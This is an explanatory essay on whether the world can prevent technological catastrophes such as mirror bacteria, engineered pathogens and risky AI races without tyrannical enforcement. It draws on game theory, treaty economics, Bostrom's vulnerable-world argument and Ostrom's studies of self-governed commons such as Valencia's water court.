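# Can humanity coordinate to avoid catastrophe without a degree of tyranny?

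## What is the trade-off between preventing catastrophe and avoiding tyranny?

People have proposed uniting humankind under one political authority since ancient times, and for much of that history their main reason was to prevent war. Dante, in the early fourteenth century, wanted a universal monarch who could judge between quarrelling kings. In the twentieth century, new technology gave people another reason. Nuclear weapons, and later the prospect of engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence, raised the possibility that a single government, company or small group could cause worldwide harm, and that only a power able to compel all of them would reliably prevent it.

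A power that can compel the whole world can also oppress it, and its victims would have nowhere to flee and no outside ally to call on. The same objection has long been made to a universal ruler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *World Government* (2006) groups the objections to world government into claims that it is infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary.

### A danger that any one state could release

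Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, describe two main dangers. Immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria, which could then kill people, animals and crops. The predators of natural bacteria might also leave them alone, allowing them to spread across the globe. Containment and countermeasures would probably fail. The three put the first mirror bacterium at least ten years away and know of nobody trying to make one, but they think a concerted effort and $500 million to $1 billion might shorten the wait. BBC Science Focus reports that some experts worry about a bioterrorist, a rogue state or merely a curious scientist.

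Many of the world's roughly 200 governments could find that much money. Suppose that 199 of them ban the work and the last one refuses, perhaps out of suspicion or because a minister expects the work to produce valuable drugs. The others can argue, offer money and cut off trade. If none of that works, they can only prevent the work physically, through inspections without permission, sabotage and, in the end, invasion. The last state could be a nuclear-armed great power, so to be sure of succeeding, the enforcer has to be stronger than any state, and it could use that strength for purposes unrelated to microbiology.

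A single state's refusal matters partly because of arithmetic. If each of 200 states had a 99 per cent chance of abstaining, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them abstained would be 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance overall, each state could have only about one chance in 20,000 of failing. These figures are not estimates, because real governments watch, copy and threaten one another, but universal restraint does tend to become less likely as the number of states grows. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that continued invention may make devastation extremely likely without far stronger policing and global governance. He writes that if one malicious person could use a pathogen to kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to fail to put the necessary controls in place,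 including a state that refuses because it values its citizens' privacy.

But mirror bacteria are a fairly easy case, because hardly anybody wants them. Several scientists who once worked toward creating them now oppose it. Cuéllar and colleagues recommend starting with promises from research funders, then adopting binding policy. UNESCO's bioethics committee has gone further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, however, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady regrets that the major scientific bodies have not put one in place. If agreement is taking years even in this case, it should take longer when a danger comes with profit or military advantage.

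### The vocabulary of cooperation

A state that abstains gives up something, even if only a potential drug, while everyone shares the benefit. Economists call this kind of benefit a *public good* because it is impractical to exclude anyone from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Street lighting and clean air are common examples, and a world free of mirror bacteria would be another. An *externality* is an effect of an action on people other than the one who acts, such as factory smoke or the risk that one laboratory imposes on eight billion other people.

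In a *collective action problem*, each party does better by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. *Free riding* means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint or effort without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that when nobody contributes, the collective action problem is at its worst, but nobody is free riding because there is no benefit to enjoy. It also distinguishes between contributing by giving something up, as when people volunteer to defend their country, and contributing by holding back, as when they limit pollution. Preventing a technological disaster mostly requires holding back. This creates a difficulty, because a state that secretly stops holding back may for some time look exactly like one that has kept its word.

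States face all this under *anarchy*, which scholars of international relations define as the absence of any authority above states. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly, since states trade, sign treaties and mostly leave each other in peace. Bostrom treats anarchy as a matter of degree and also applies the idea to individuals, because even well-run states cannot fully control them or prevent every crime, including murder.

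Two small games show different reasons cooperation can fail. In both, states A and B each choose to pursue a dangerous programme or abstain from it. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B abstains | B pursues |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A pursues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B abstains, A gets 4 by pursuing and only 3 by abstaining. If B pursues, A gets 1 by pursuing and 0 by abstaining. So A pursues regardless of what B does. B reasons the same way, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by abstaining. Trust does not help, because even if A were certain that B would abstain, A would gain by cheating. The name "prisoner's dilemma" comes from a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners leniency for confessing. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering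 the game in 1950.

**Assurance game**

| | B abstains | B pursues |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A pursues** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses these payoffs in a tale, taken from Rousseau, of two hunters who can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. With these payoffs, neither side gains by cheating on a partner who cooperates, but cooperation can still fail if one side doubts the other. If A puts the probability that B will abstain at *p*, abstaining is worth 4*p* to A on average and pursuing is worth 3, so A abstains only when more than 75 per cent sure that B will too. With 199 other states, any of which could spoil the result, A could be that sure of them all only if each were about 99.86 per cent likely to abstain (again assuming independence).

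In an assurance game, *verification*, finding out whether the others are keeping their side, can be enough. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, something has to change the payoffs. With the numbers above, a penalty of more than 1 point, reliably imposed on whoever pursues, makes abstaining the better choice in every case. Hobbes proposed this remedy for disorder inside a country. As the entry on free riding explains, the watching and punishing continually use up resources that willing cooperators would have saved.

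Much of the argument about particular technologies is about which payoff table fits. Nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, which makes the situation more like a prisoner's dilemma. Mirror bacteria seem to offer so little benefit that the assurance game would probably be the better model if every player were a government that wanted to survive.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has pointed out that in some games, a lone defector leaves the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Someone who dodges a clean-air rule makes the air only slightly dirtier, but the last armed state in a disarmed world can subjugate the rest, and states that foresee this may refuse to disarm. Both tables also assume that players dislike the bad outcome. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Penalties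 do not deter them, so somebody would have to stop them physically.

### Coordination, coercion, centralisation and tyranny

These four are quite easy to separate, but the debate often treats them as inseparable, so a person who asks for more of one seems to be asking for all of them.

*Coordination* means fitting separate actions together to reach a result the parties prefer. Sometimes the parties lack only information, as when two friends agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different cathedrals. Game theorists often reserve "coordination problem" for such cases, while political writers also use "coordinate" for harder cases, in which interests conflict.

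Coercion is getting others to do something, or to refrain, by force or the threat of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis, in which one party credibly tells another that an act will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive, and the other refrains partly for that reason. According to the same entry, few people think coercion is always wrong, since no society seems able to function without some of it. Scott Anderson (2011), who understands coercion as a form of enforcement, argues that a state's authority depends on its monopoly on the right to coerce.

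*Centralisation* concerns how many bodies make the decisions. It does not require force. A bureau near Paris computes the world's reference time, and countries set their clocks by it because doing so is convenient. Coercion can also occur without a centre, as in blood feuds or when several governments each decide to stop trading with a neighbour.

*Tyranny* is coercive power that those subject to it cannot check, contest or remove. A tax office coerces people, but it is not a tyranny if taxpayers can appeal, judges can overrule it, and voters can replace the parliament that sets the rates. Tyranny can also exist within a single household. In 1848 John Stuart Mill, writing about laws that gave a wife's property to her husband and compelled her to live with him, described her as exposed to almost any amount of "moral and even physical tyranny".

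On this definition, a ruler whom nobody can remove is a tyrant even if they govern mildly. A harsh law is not tyrannical if the next parliament can repeal it. Tyranny comes in degrees because checks on power can be strong, weak or merely nominal.

Some libertarians count any coercion without consent as a degree of tyranny. The closest well-known argument is Nozick's, which is about forced payment. He imagined a gang that throws books into people's houses and then demands money, and argued that the gang acts unfairly and a householder who refuses to pay does not. Critics reply with the example of a village threatened by tigers, where a fence protects either everyone or no one. A villager who refuses to help build it does seem to treat the others unfairly. Protection against a pandemic seems much more like the fence than the books. But even if refusing to help is unfair, it doesn't follow that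 the others may use force.

So part of the dispute is over what "tyranny" means. If it means any coercion without consent, then compelling even one unwilling state to join is tyranny. People who define it as unchecked power still have to find out whether a power strong enough to compel the last holdout could be checked.

### How much enforcement, over whom, and with what checks

"Enforcement" can mean anything from social disapproval to military force. The six levels below are a working scale, not a standard one from the literature. The everyday examples all involve the same lake, which several fishing clubs depend on.

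| Level | What it involves | On the lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norms and unilateral restraint | Anglers throw back small fish because decent anglers do |
| 2 | Pledges with reporting | Each club promises a limit and writes its catch in a shared logbook |
| 3 | Verified agreements | Clubs open their cool boxes on the jetty for the others to count |
| 4 | Verification with penalties imposed by members | The other clubs bar an overfishing club from their boat ramps for a month |
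| 5 | An international body that can itself inspect and stop activities | A warden whom the clubs jointly employ boards boats and takes nets away |
| 6 | A world authority with superior force | One authority has the only armed boats and could defeat all the clubs together |

The largest step is the last, from level 5 to level 6, because a level 5 warden still depends on the clubs, which could dismiss him or, if necessary, overpower him, and at level 6 they could no longer do either. The proposed promises by funders about mirror bacteria belong at level 1 or 2. Stopping an unwilling great power would need something close to level 6, unless other great powers stopped it themselves.

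The scale doesn't distinguish between monitoring states, facilities and individuals. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, so inspectors can concentrate on the plants that make them and largely ignore individuals. Bostrom suggests a similar approach for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a machine to make it. Where a danger needs only common materials and a little knowledge, inspectors have no such facilities to concentrate on and must monitor everyone. A level 5 body that inspects fifty factories could therefore intrude on ordinary life far less than a level 3 agreement under which governments verify what every citizen does at home.

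It also leaves out who can check the enforcer. Two bodies with the same powers of inspection can differ in whether a court can restrain them, whether the people they inspect can appeal, and whether anyone can dismiss their heads. A global tyranny would lack the outside safeguards that remain under a national one, such as exiles, foreign newspapers and neighbouring countries that do things differently. Bostrom observes that a world government would be a single point of failure, because once a pernicious ideology or interest group had captured it, the regime might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way.

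There are four main views on this trade-off. Some hold that voluntary cooperation is enough, and they can cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented groups that managed shared natural resources without state regulation or private ownership. Others hold that strong enforcement is necessary and justified despite its harms, because some dangers are so great that even a single failure anywhere is unacceptable. A third group believes enforcement would do more harm than the dangers it is meant to prevent. Rousseau voiced a similar suspicion in 1756, when he wrote that a federation of Europe could come only by revolution and might do more harm in the moment than it would prevent for ages. A fourth group holds that enforcement can be both strong and accountable if courts, votes and rival powers are set up at the same time as the inspectors.

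## Why do states fail to stop a danger that all of them fear?

A government can fear a disaster and still prefer to have other governments pay to prevent it. If the others succeed, it is protected without contributing, and if they fail, its contribution might not have made much difference. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when this reasoning makes an agreement fail and what can prevent that. Most of their examples are about climate change, but the models apply to any danger with similar costs and benefits.

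### Large groups and common pastures

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not contribute to a common goal, even if they all agree on the goal and on how to reach it. He was disputing the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it. He thought they would contribute only if they were coerced or offered a separate incentive that only contributors receive, such as the cheap insurance a trade union gives its members. Olson thought that most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership.

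The argument depends on each member's share of the benefit. Suppose a flood wall costs 100 and saves a valley 300 in damage. A landowner who owns half the valley saves 150, so she would build the wall even if she had to pay for it alone. If 300 equal households own the valley, each saves 1 and none will build. Olson concluded that small groups, and groups with one dominant member, often provide some of a shared good, though usually less than would be best for them all. The landowner stops raising the wall once another foot costs more than it saves her, even if it would save her neighbours a good deal. Her neighbours pay nothing for the wall that protects them, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

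The sociologists Oliver and Marwell, in *Paradox of Group Size*, question whether size makes cooperation harder, because larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. Their argument is strong when a few willing contributors can do the whole job. It is much weaker for a ban that every state must keep, because each additional state is another that might refuse.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to every herdsman. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the money it brings but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone adds cows until the pasture fails. Hardin did not expect appeals to conscience to help. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and his example was the law against bank robbery, which stops people from treating a bank as a commons. Hardin wrote mainly about population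 growth and most wanted to restrict the freedom to have children, so his formula can justify very intrusive rules.

Inside a country, coercion can be "mutually agreed" without everyone's consent. The police arrest a robber even if he never consented to the law. A treaty, however, binds only the states that join it, so coercion between states could not begin until all of them accepted it, and any of them could decline.

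### Why a treaty stays small

No authority above states can enforce a treaty, so it has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member gains by leaving or breaking it. The economist Scott Barrett modelled such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and concluded that they do little when many countries share the resource. A simple model of this kind shows why.

There are *N* identical states. A state that acts (by cutting pollution, say, or giving up a dangerous line of research) loses *c* and gives every state, itself included, a benefit *b*. No state gains by acting alone, because *b* is less than *c*, but all would gain if all acted, because *c* is less than *Nb*. States first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, and each outsider does whatever is best for itself.

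Suppose an action against the danger costs the state that takes it *c* and gives every state a benefit of *b*. If *k* states join a treaty, each member's action is worth *kb* to the members together, so they act only if *kb* is at least *c*. The stable treaty is the smallest one that meets this condition. If there are 100 states, the cost is 10 and the benefit is 3, the stable treaty has four members, because an action is worth 12 to four members but only 9 to three.

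| | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All 100 states get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four members** | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 | 1,160 |
| **Five members** | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 | 1,450 |
| **All 100 states** | 300 − 10 = 290 | none outside | 29,000 |

A treaty with five members would be better for everyone than one with four, but it would not last. The fifth member gets 5 by staying and 12 by leaving, because the other four still find it worthwhile to act. With only four members, no member gains by leaving, because the remaining three would stop acting and the leaver would get nothing. So the treaty settles at four members and achieves about 4 per cent of the available gain.

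This bleak result depends on a few assumptions. The states are identical, so there is no equivalent of the big landowner who would pay alone, and they decide only once. Outsiders enjoy the full benefit, and members can punish a departure only by ceasing to act themselves. If all 100 states had joined and swore to stop acting as soon as one left, none would leave if they believed the threat. But they would not believe it, because the other 99 would each have to give up 287 to punish a state that had gained 7 by leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about free riders in general, that the contributors cannot refuse to go along without harming themselves.

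In the model, fewer states cooperate when there is more to gain. When the benefit *b* falls from 3 to 0.3, the stable treaty grows to 34 members, who achieve about a third of a much smaller possible gain. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett says that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve most, which he calls an important but depressing result. When the benefit from acting is larger, fewer states are needed to make acting worthwhile, so more states can safely leave it to them.

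Letting states choose how much to do doesn't help much. In a standard version of the model, where each further unit of cuts costs steadily more, the stable treaty has three members however many states there are. If there are 100 states and each would cut its emissions by 1 unit on its own, the three members each cut 3 units instead. That raises the world's total cuts from 100 units to 106, while the best total for all the states together would be 10,000.

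Real treaties often have far more than the three or four members the model predicts, and states mostly comply with them. Barrett suggests that free riding can take another form, in which every state joins a treaty that requires very little. States may also mainly sign treaties that require only what they would have done anyway. A good record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that treaties can make states give up something they badly want.

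### When a catastrophe enforces the agreement

So far we have assumed that each state's action reduces the harm by a fixed amount. Some disasters instead have a threshold, as when a fish population falls too low to recover. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), Barrett shows that a known threshold can completely change states' incentives.

Suppose acting still costs each of the same 100 states 10, but its only benefit is to prevent a disaster in which each would lose 50, and which is certain unless they all act. A state that expects the other 99 to act will act too, because it would lose 10 by acting and 50 by holding back. No state gains by leaving, so the treaty needs no penalties. But a state that expects even one other to hold back will also hold back, since the disaster would happen anyway and it can at least save its 10. This is an assurance game, and a treaty can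 solve it by giving every state good reason to expect the others to act.

Now suppose nobody knows where the threshold is, and one withdrawal raises the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. Leaving adds 1 per cent of 50, or 0.5, to the state's expected loss and saves it 10, so it leaves. The expected loss of all 100 states together rises by 50, five times what the leaver saves, but the leaver bears only a hundredth of that. Fear alone would keep it in the treaty only if it stood to lose 1,000 or more in the disaster, or if one withdrawal raised the chance of disaster by at least 20 points.

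Barrett finds much the same in his fuller model. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be makes little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it usually makes coordination collapse. Laboratory experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg support the theory. Uncertainty about the threshold can be large. Barrett cites scientists who put the level of carbon dioxide that would endanger the great polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million. With a new technology, nobody may know which experiment would cause the disaster.

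States may still fail to prevent a catastrophe when they know the threshold. In one of Barrett's examples, with 20 states, prevention is worthwhile for the group if each state would lose at least 50 from the catastrophe. But a state gains by staying in the agreement only if it would lose at least 420.5 from the catastrophe. When the loss falls between those figures, the states fail to prevent the catastrophe, even though they would all be better off preventing it.

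Even the threat of extinction may not make states act, because few governments seem to count the loss to people not yet born. Barrett discusses the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that the expected loss from climate catastrophe could be infinite. If so, a government that counted the whole loss should do everything it can, whether or not other countries join in. Maggi and Staiger (2022), in *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*, include the loss to future generations in a model of climate catastrophe, in which a country's policies affect later generations as well as other countries.

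### What penalties can do

In the example with 100 states, a state that leaves while the others carry on saves 10 but loses the benefit of 3 from its own action, so it gains 7. A penalty of more than 7 would therefore keep all 100 in if it were certain to be imposed. Making it certain is hard because penalties usually hurt the states that impose them too. Barrett explains that a larger gain from leaving requires a larger penalty, which does more harm to the states that impose it and is less credible.

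Tariffs are a promising penalty because a small tariff can leave the importing country better off, since foreign sellers bear part of it. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that would agree on a carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. He found that without penalties on outsiders, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little, but with small trade penalties, a large coalition that cuts them deeply can be stable.

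How many countries join the club depends on its carbon price and the tariff it charges non-members. Nordhaus modelled participation at different levels of both, according to *A new model for climate treaties* (2014), IIASA's account of a lecture he gave at the Austrian research institute. A higher carbon price makes joining more expensive and a higher tariff makes staying out more expensive, so a club with a high carbon price and a low tariff will have few members.

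Barrett warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He had argued earlier that such penalties are fair only against free riders, and that a country with no stake in the public good may need to be paid as well as threatened. He also thought it virtually impossible to calculate the emissions behind every traded product. Nordhaus avoids that calculation with a tariff on all imports, but this also hits exporters who pollute very little. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which Barrett regards as a success, threatened countries outside the treaty with restrictions on a much narrower range of goods.

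Later models keep the idea of a club but change its design. Thomas Bourany (2024) examines how to design a climate agreement that deals with both free riding and unequal effects on countries. Terrence Iverson (2024) proposes two tiers. Countries in the first set their own carbon prices, and countries in the second must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average price or face tariffs. In his calculations, only the United States and the European Union form the stable first tier, and the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination, but only a third as much as would be efficient.

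A third would be an achievement against climate change, but it would offer little protection if one laboratory in a country outside the club could release something that spread everywhere. Trade penalties belong at level 4 of the enforcement scale, where members impose the penalties themselves. They work on governments that value their trade more than the forbidden activity. A government that thinks a weapon is essential to its survival may accept the penalties.

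### Racing while afraid

States are also tempted to race for a new technology, because the first to develop it may gain a lasting advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which every team would prefer to avoid a disaster.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

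Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also makes disaster more likely by *ε* if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when capability matters more relative to corner-cutting.

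The information that teams have also matters. These are the chances of disaster when *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas:

| What teams know about capability | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be careful without losing its lead only if the second team is far behind. Armstrong and colleagues therefore find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity and the importance of capability are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

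Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because the winner of a large field is probably a strong team, which has less need to cut corners. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster is about 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

This is not a case against inspection, because the dangerous information in the model is about capability, and an inspector who checked precautions would not be reporting that. The model also leaves out agreements, which the three authors suggest teams could use to escape the race. They add that secrecy can make the necessary trust harder to build. But an inspection regime that revealed how close the runner-up was might do some harm as well as good.

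The model assumes that there is one prize, that all teams have the same enmity toward each other, and that the risk depends only on the winner's precautions. These are strong assumptions, so the exact percentages mean little outside the model. But it does show that teams can run a high risk of a disaster none of them wants, simply because each is afraid of losing.

### One failure or one success

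In Barrett's basic treaty model, the parties' contributions add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other ways contributions can combine. The supply of a *weakest-link* good equals the smallest contribution. A sea wall, for example, protects only as well as its lowest stretch. With a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution counts, so one party can supply everybody.

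| Danger | What protection resembles | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria or an engineered pathogen | Weakest link | One release could spread everywhere |
| Nuclear war | Weakest link among armed states | Any one of them could start it |
| Gradual climate change | Sum of contributions | A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it |
| An asteroid heading for Earth | Best shot | One successful deflection protects everyone |
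| Dangerous advanced AI | Weakest link if any developer could cause a disaster | One careless developer could undo everyone else's caution |

Some dangers belong in more than one row. To prevent the release of a pathogen, every laboratory has to keep its samples contained, but a single laboratory can invent a vaccine. A method for making AI safer might also be a best-shot good, if its inventor shared it and everyone else used it.

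Free riding should be least common with weakest-link goods, because a party that contributes less worsens the result for everyone, including itself. It should be most common with best-shot goods, where each party hopes another will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found both patterns in the laboratory. With *weaker-link* goods, the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001), a paper on institutions between states, shows that self-enforcing arrangements can improve results for these goods as well.

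This looks encouraging for mirror bacteria, but it assumes that everyone wants protection and can afford it. If a government is too poor to monitor its laboratories, others can pay for the monitoring. If it cares less about the danger than they do, its weak precautions limit everyone's safety, and it can demand a lot in return for cooperating. Someone who wants the disaster has no reason to contribute. Best-shot dangers rarely call for coercion, since a rich country can often afford to act alone. The case for forcing the last holdout to comply therefore applies mostly to weakest-link dangers.

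### Repetition, reputation and domestic politics

States deal with one another for decades, so a state that cheats can expect retaliation. Suppose two states play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each threatens to pursue forever once the other has cheated. Cheating then gains 1 point immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If a state values each round at *d* times the one before, it does at least as well by abstaining whenever *d* is at least one third, so even fairly impatient governments could cooperate.

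Game theorists have proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome by threatening to punish cheats in later rounds. Barrett objects that the proof assumes the players never renegotiate. After someone has cheated, the others may prefer a fresh start to years of punishment that also hurts them, and a cheat who foresees this has little to fear. With three or more players, there may be no treaty that solves this problem and secures full cooperation. Moreover, states can retaliate against a programme only if they discover it before it causes a disaster that destroys them.

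The simple treaty model omits the damage that breaking a treaty does to a state's reputation. A government that breaks its word may find it harder to make other agreements, and even states unaffected by its cheating may punish it to protect respect for treaties in general. But this mainly deters states from breaking treaties they have joined, because a state that never signed, or withdrew with proper notice, has broken no promise.

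The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker weighing national costs against national benefits. Within a country, those costs and benefits fall on different people. The British Academy's *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* notes that the costs of climate action are concentrated among fossil fuel producers, who pass them on to consumers or lobby against the policy. A government may therefore refuse an agreement that would benefit its country as a whole. Olson's argument partly explains this, because a few companies with a lot to lose can organise more easily than millions of people who would each gain a little.

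## How far can people cooperate without a central ruler?

Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, has shared pastures for centuries, but unlike the pasture Hardin imagined, they have rules. Regulations from 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows up the mountain in summer than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who exceeded this quota, and the official kept half of each fine. Cows were hard to hide because somebody counted them on arrival to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. The village has avoided overgrazing, and the land is still productive.

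Törbel's villagers had known both private and communal property for at least five centuries. They owned their gardens and grainfields privately and kept the high pastures, which yield little per hectare, in common. Ostrom (1990) describes the village in *Governing the Commons*. The book challenged many scholars' assumption that people who shared a forest or a fishery could not organise themselves, so either the state had to run it or private owners had to divide it up.

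### How Valencia's farmers share water

The farmland around Valencia, in eastern Spain, gets little rain and depends on canals fed by the Turia River. In a dry season, stealing water could save a farmer's whole crop. Eighty-four farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery in 1435 to approve written rules on who had rights to the water, how they would share it in bad years and what fines they would charge.

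The right to water goes with the land. When the river is low, the farmers on a canal take turns, from the head of the channel to its tail. On his turn, a farmer may take as much water as he needs, provided he doesn't waste any. If he isn't ready to open his gate, he has to wait for the next round. In an extreme drought, the crops in most need come first, and officials increasingly decide how long each farmer may keep his gate open.

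Much of the monitoring takes almost no extra effort, because a farmer waiting for his turn has good reason to watch the one ahead of him. Paid ditch-riders also patrol the canals. They answer to the syndic, the canal's chief officer. The farmers elect him every two or three years, and he must farm land on the canal himself. Anyone with a complaint against a neighbour, a ditch-rider or the syndic can take it to a water court, which has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The syndics of seven canals act as judges, but a syndic steps aside when a case involves his own canal. They use no lawyers and decide on the spot, in front of a crowd.

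The best evidence on penalties comes from Castellón, another irrigated district with similar institutions, where the books of fines for 1443 and 1486 have survived. Guards and farmers brought 441 cases in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Officials were authorised to impose high fines but charged a few pennies at most. Ostrom estimates that Castellón's farmers had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water, and the books record about 200 thefts, or fewer than one per hundred opportunities. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the farmers would still have kept the rules about 97 per cent of the time.

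The same book describes more clearly how Japanese villages that shared mountain forests and meadows punished repeat offenders. Young men called "detectives" patrolled on horseback. For an occasional offence, a detective could demand cash and sake, which he kept for his own entertainment. Offenders also lost what they had gathered and had to pay the village to get their tools and horses back. The written penalties rose with the offender's record and the seriousness of the offence, and the village could eventually ostracise or banish him.

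Ostrom explains the small first fines with an idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who studied why people pay taxes. Most taxpayers are willing to pay if they believe that others are paying too, and the threat of punishment for evaders gives them that confidence. In a village, a small fine that everybody hears about gives people the same confidence by showing that someone is watching. It also avoids turning a usually honest farmer who stole in a desperate week against the system.

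These communities governed themselves, but in all of Ostrom's long-lasting cases people spent time and money on monitoring and punishment. She concluded that reputation and shared norms were not enough by themselves to keep cooperation stable. Valencia's ditch-riders are much like the jointly employed warden at level 5 of the enforcement scale.

### Eight principles, tested on other communities

Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from successful cases she had chosen because they had lasted, and she called the list speculative. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested the list against 91 later studies, which contained 77 cases detailed enough to code separately. It split three of the principles into two parts each. It counted a case as fitting a principle if the community followed the principle and managed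 its resource successfully, or did not follow it and failed.

| Ostrom's principle | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 29 | 13 |
| 2. The rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| Users' benefits match what they put in | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 36 | 13 |
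| 4. Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 50 | 13 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Penalties grow with the offence | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| 7. Outside governments let users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation | 34 | 17 |

The rows on monitoring are the most relevant to tyranny. Ten of the 42 communities with monitors failed. But 27 of the 28 communities whose monitors were users or answered to users succeeded, compared with only 2 of the 10 whose monitors were neither users nor accountable to them. One study in the review compared two forests in Nepal. In one, the villagers hired, paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the authorities paid the guards, the villagers didn't supervise them, and people had begun to take too much timber.

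These figures show an association, and the causation could partly run the other way. In one group of Indian villages, forests with guards were in worse condition than forests without them, apparently because people hired guards once their forest was already in trouble. Some critics think close-knit communities don't need penalties. In one account of water management in Zimbabwe, for instance, people preferred to spend time reaching consensus rather than punish one another.

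The principles seem to work best in combination. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases using a stricter definition of success that also ruled out serious conflict and mistrust. The successful communities followed an average of 8.7 of the 11 principles and part-principles, compared with 4.3 for the unsuccessful ones.

### What happens when people can punish free riders

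Researchers can use laboratory experiments to approximate assigning guards to villages at random, which they cannot do in practice. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 units of money per round and could keep them or put them into a common pot. Each unit in the pot paid 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6 in total. If all four contributed everything, each finished the round with 32. If only one kept everything, that student finished with 44 and the others with 24.

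In half of the rounds, players could also punish each other. They saw what the others had contributed and could pay 1 unit to take 3 from anyone. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Contributions declined when players could not punish and rose quickly when they could. Self-interest does not explain the punishment. As Sigmund (2007) points out in a review, the punishers knew that only other people would benefit if a free rider reformed.

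Fehr and Gächter's earlier experiment, reported in *Cooperation and Punishment*, compared 18 groups whose members changed every round with 10 groups that stayed together. Participants played ten rounds in which they could punish each other and ten in which they could not. Punishment raised contributions in both types of group, most of all in the stable ones, which came close to full cooperation.

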